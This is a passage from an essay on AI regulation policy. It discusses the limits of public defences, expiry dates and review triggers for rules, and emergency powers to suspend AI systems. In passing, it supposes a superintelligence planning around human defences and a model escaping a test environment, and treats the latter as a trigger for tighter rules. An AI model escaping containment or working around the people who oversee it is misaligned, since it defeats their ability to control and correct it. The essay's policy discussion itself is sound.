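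Defences also have limits, because officials have to guess which weaknesses matter and a capable attacker will look for others. Repairs can be slow, as the backlog of software flaws that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 shows. It's hard to say what public defence would work against a superintelligence that could plan around whatever people built. But better software and safer laboratories would be worth having even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear, so they are the best first investment for a government that doesn't know where the danger is.

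### Rules that can be corrected

Since nobody knows the true values in the model, a government will probably get the first version of a rule wrong. It can make mistakes easier to fix by deciding in advance when to review the rule and what evidence would lead it to change the rule.

An expiry date forces legislators to decide again whether to keep a rule. The stem-cell restrictions had none and lasted until a new president repealed them in March 2009, years after scientists had found ways around them. But temporary rules can also last. The 2018 class-wide ban on fentanyl analogues began as a two-year order, which Congress repeatedly extended and then made permanent in 2025. Renewal is a problem only if legislators renew a rule out of habit or under pressure from the companies it protects. A law could make that less likely by requiring the regulator to publish, before each vote, what the rule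 had prevented, what activity had moved elsewhere and what benefits the public had lost.

Rules can lapse too soon as well. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it, not because anyone had established that it was no longer needed. During a pause in AI training, companies could collect chips and improve their methods, then start much larger training runs on the day the pause ended. A safer design would replace an expired ban with a milder rule, such as compulsory testing, and raise the permitted size of training runs in steps.

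Review triggers can reopen a decision sooner, and they should be tied to whatever could make the rule harmful. In the illustration, the moderate rule reduces danger in the mostly visible case until rivals' gains pass 45 per cent, but in the mostly hidden case it stops helping at 7.5 per cent. A government with little idea how much is hidden would therefore need to watch rivals closely. Useful triggers might include the discovery of a large unregistered data centre, or tests showing that a foreign developer had closed half the gap since the rule began. Other triggers, such as a model escaping from a test environment, could tighten the rule. Officials would have to be able to observe each trigger, and someone other than the restricted companies should decide when it had occurred.

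Some dangers develop too quickly to wait for a scheduled review. An emergency power lets officials stop a particular system immediately, as Italy's privacy regulator did when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. The risk is that officials will use such a power for political reasons or declare one emergency after another. To limit that risk, the law could require published reasons and a right of appeal, both of which the June 2026 order lacked. It could also end each order after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it on new evidence. If investigators needed more time to understand the system, the judge could keep only its riskiest uses suspended.
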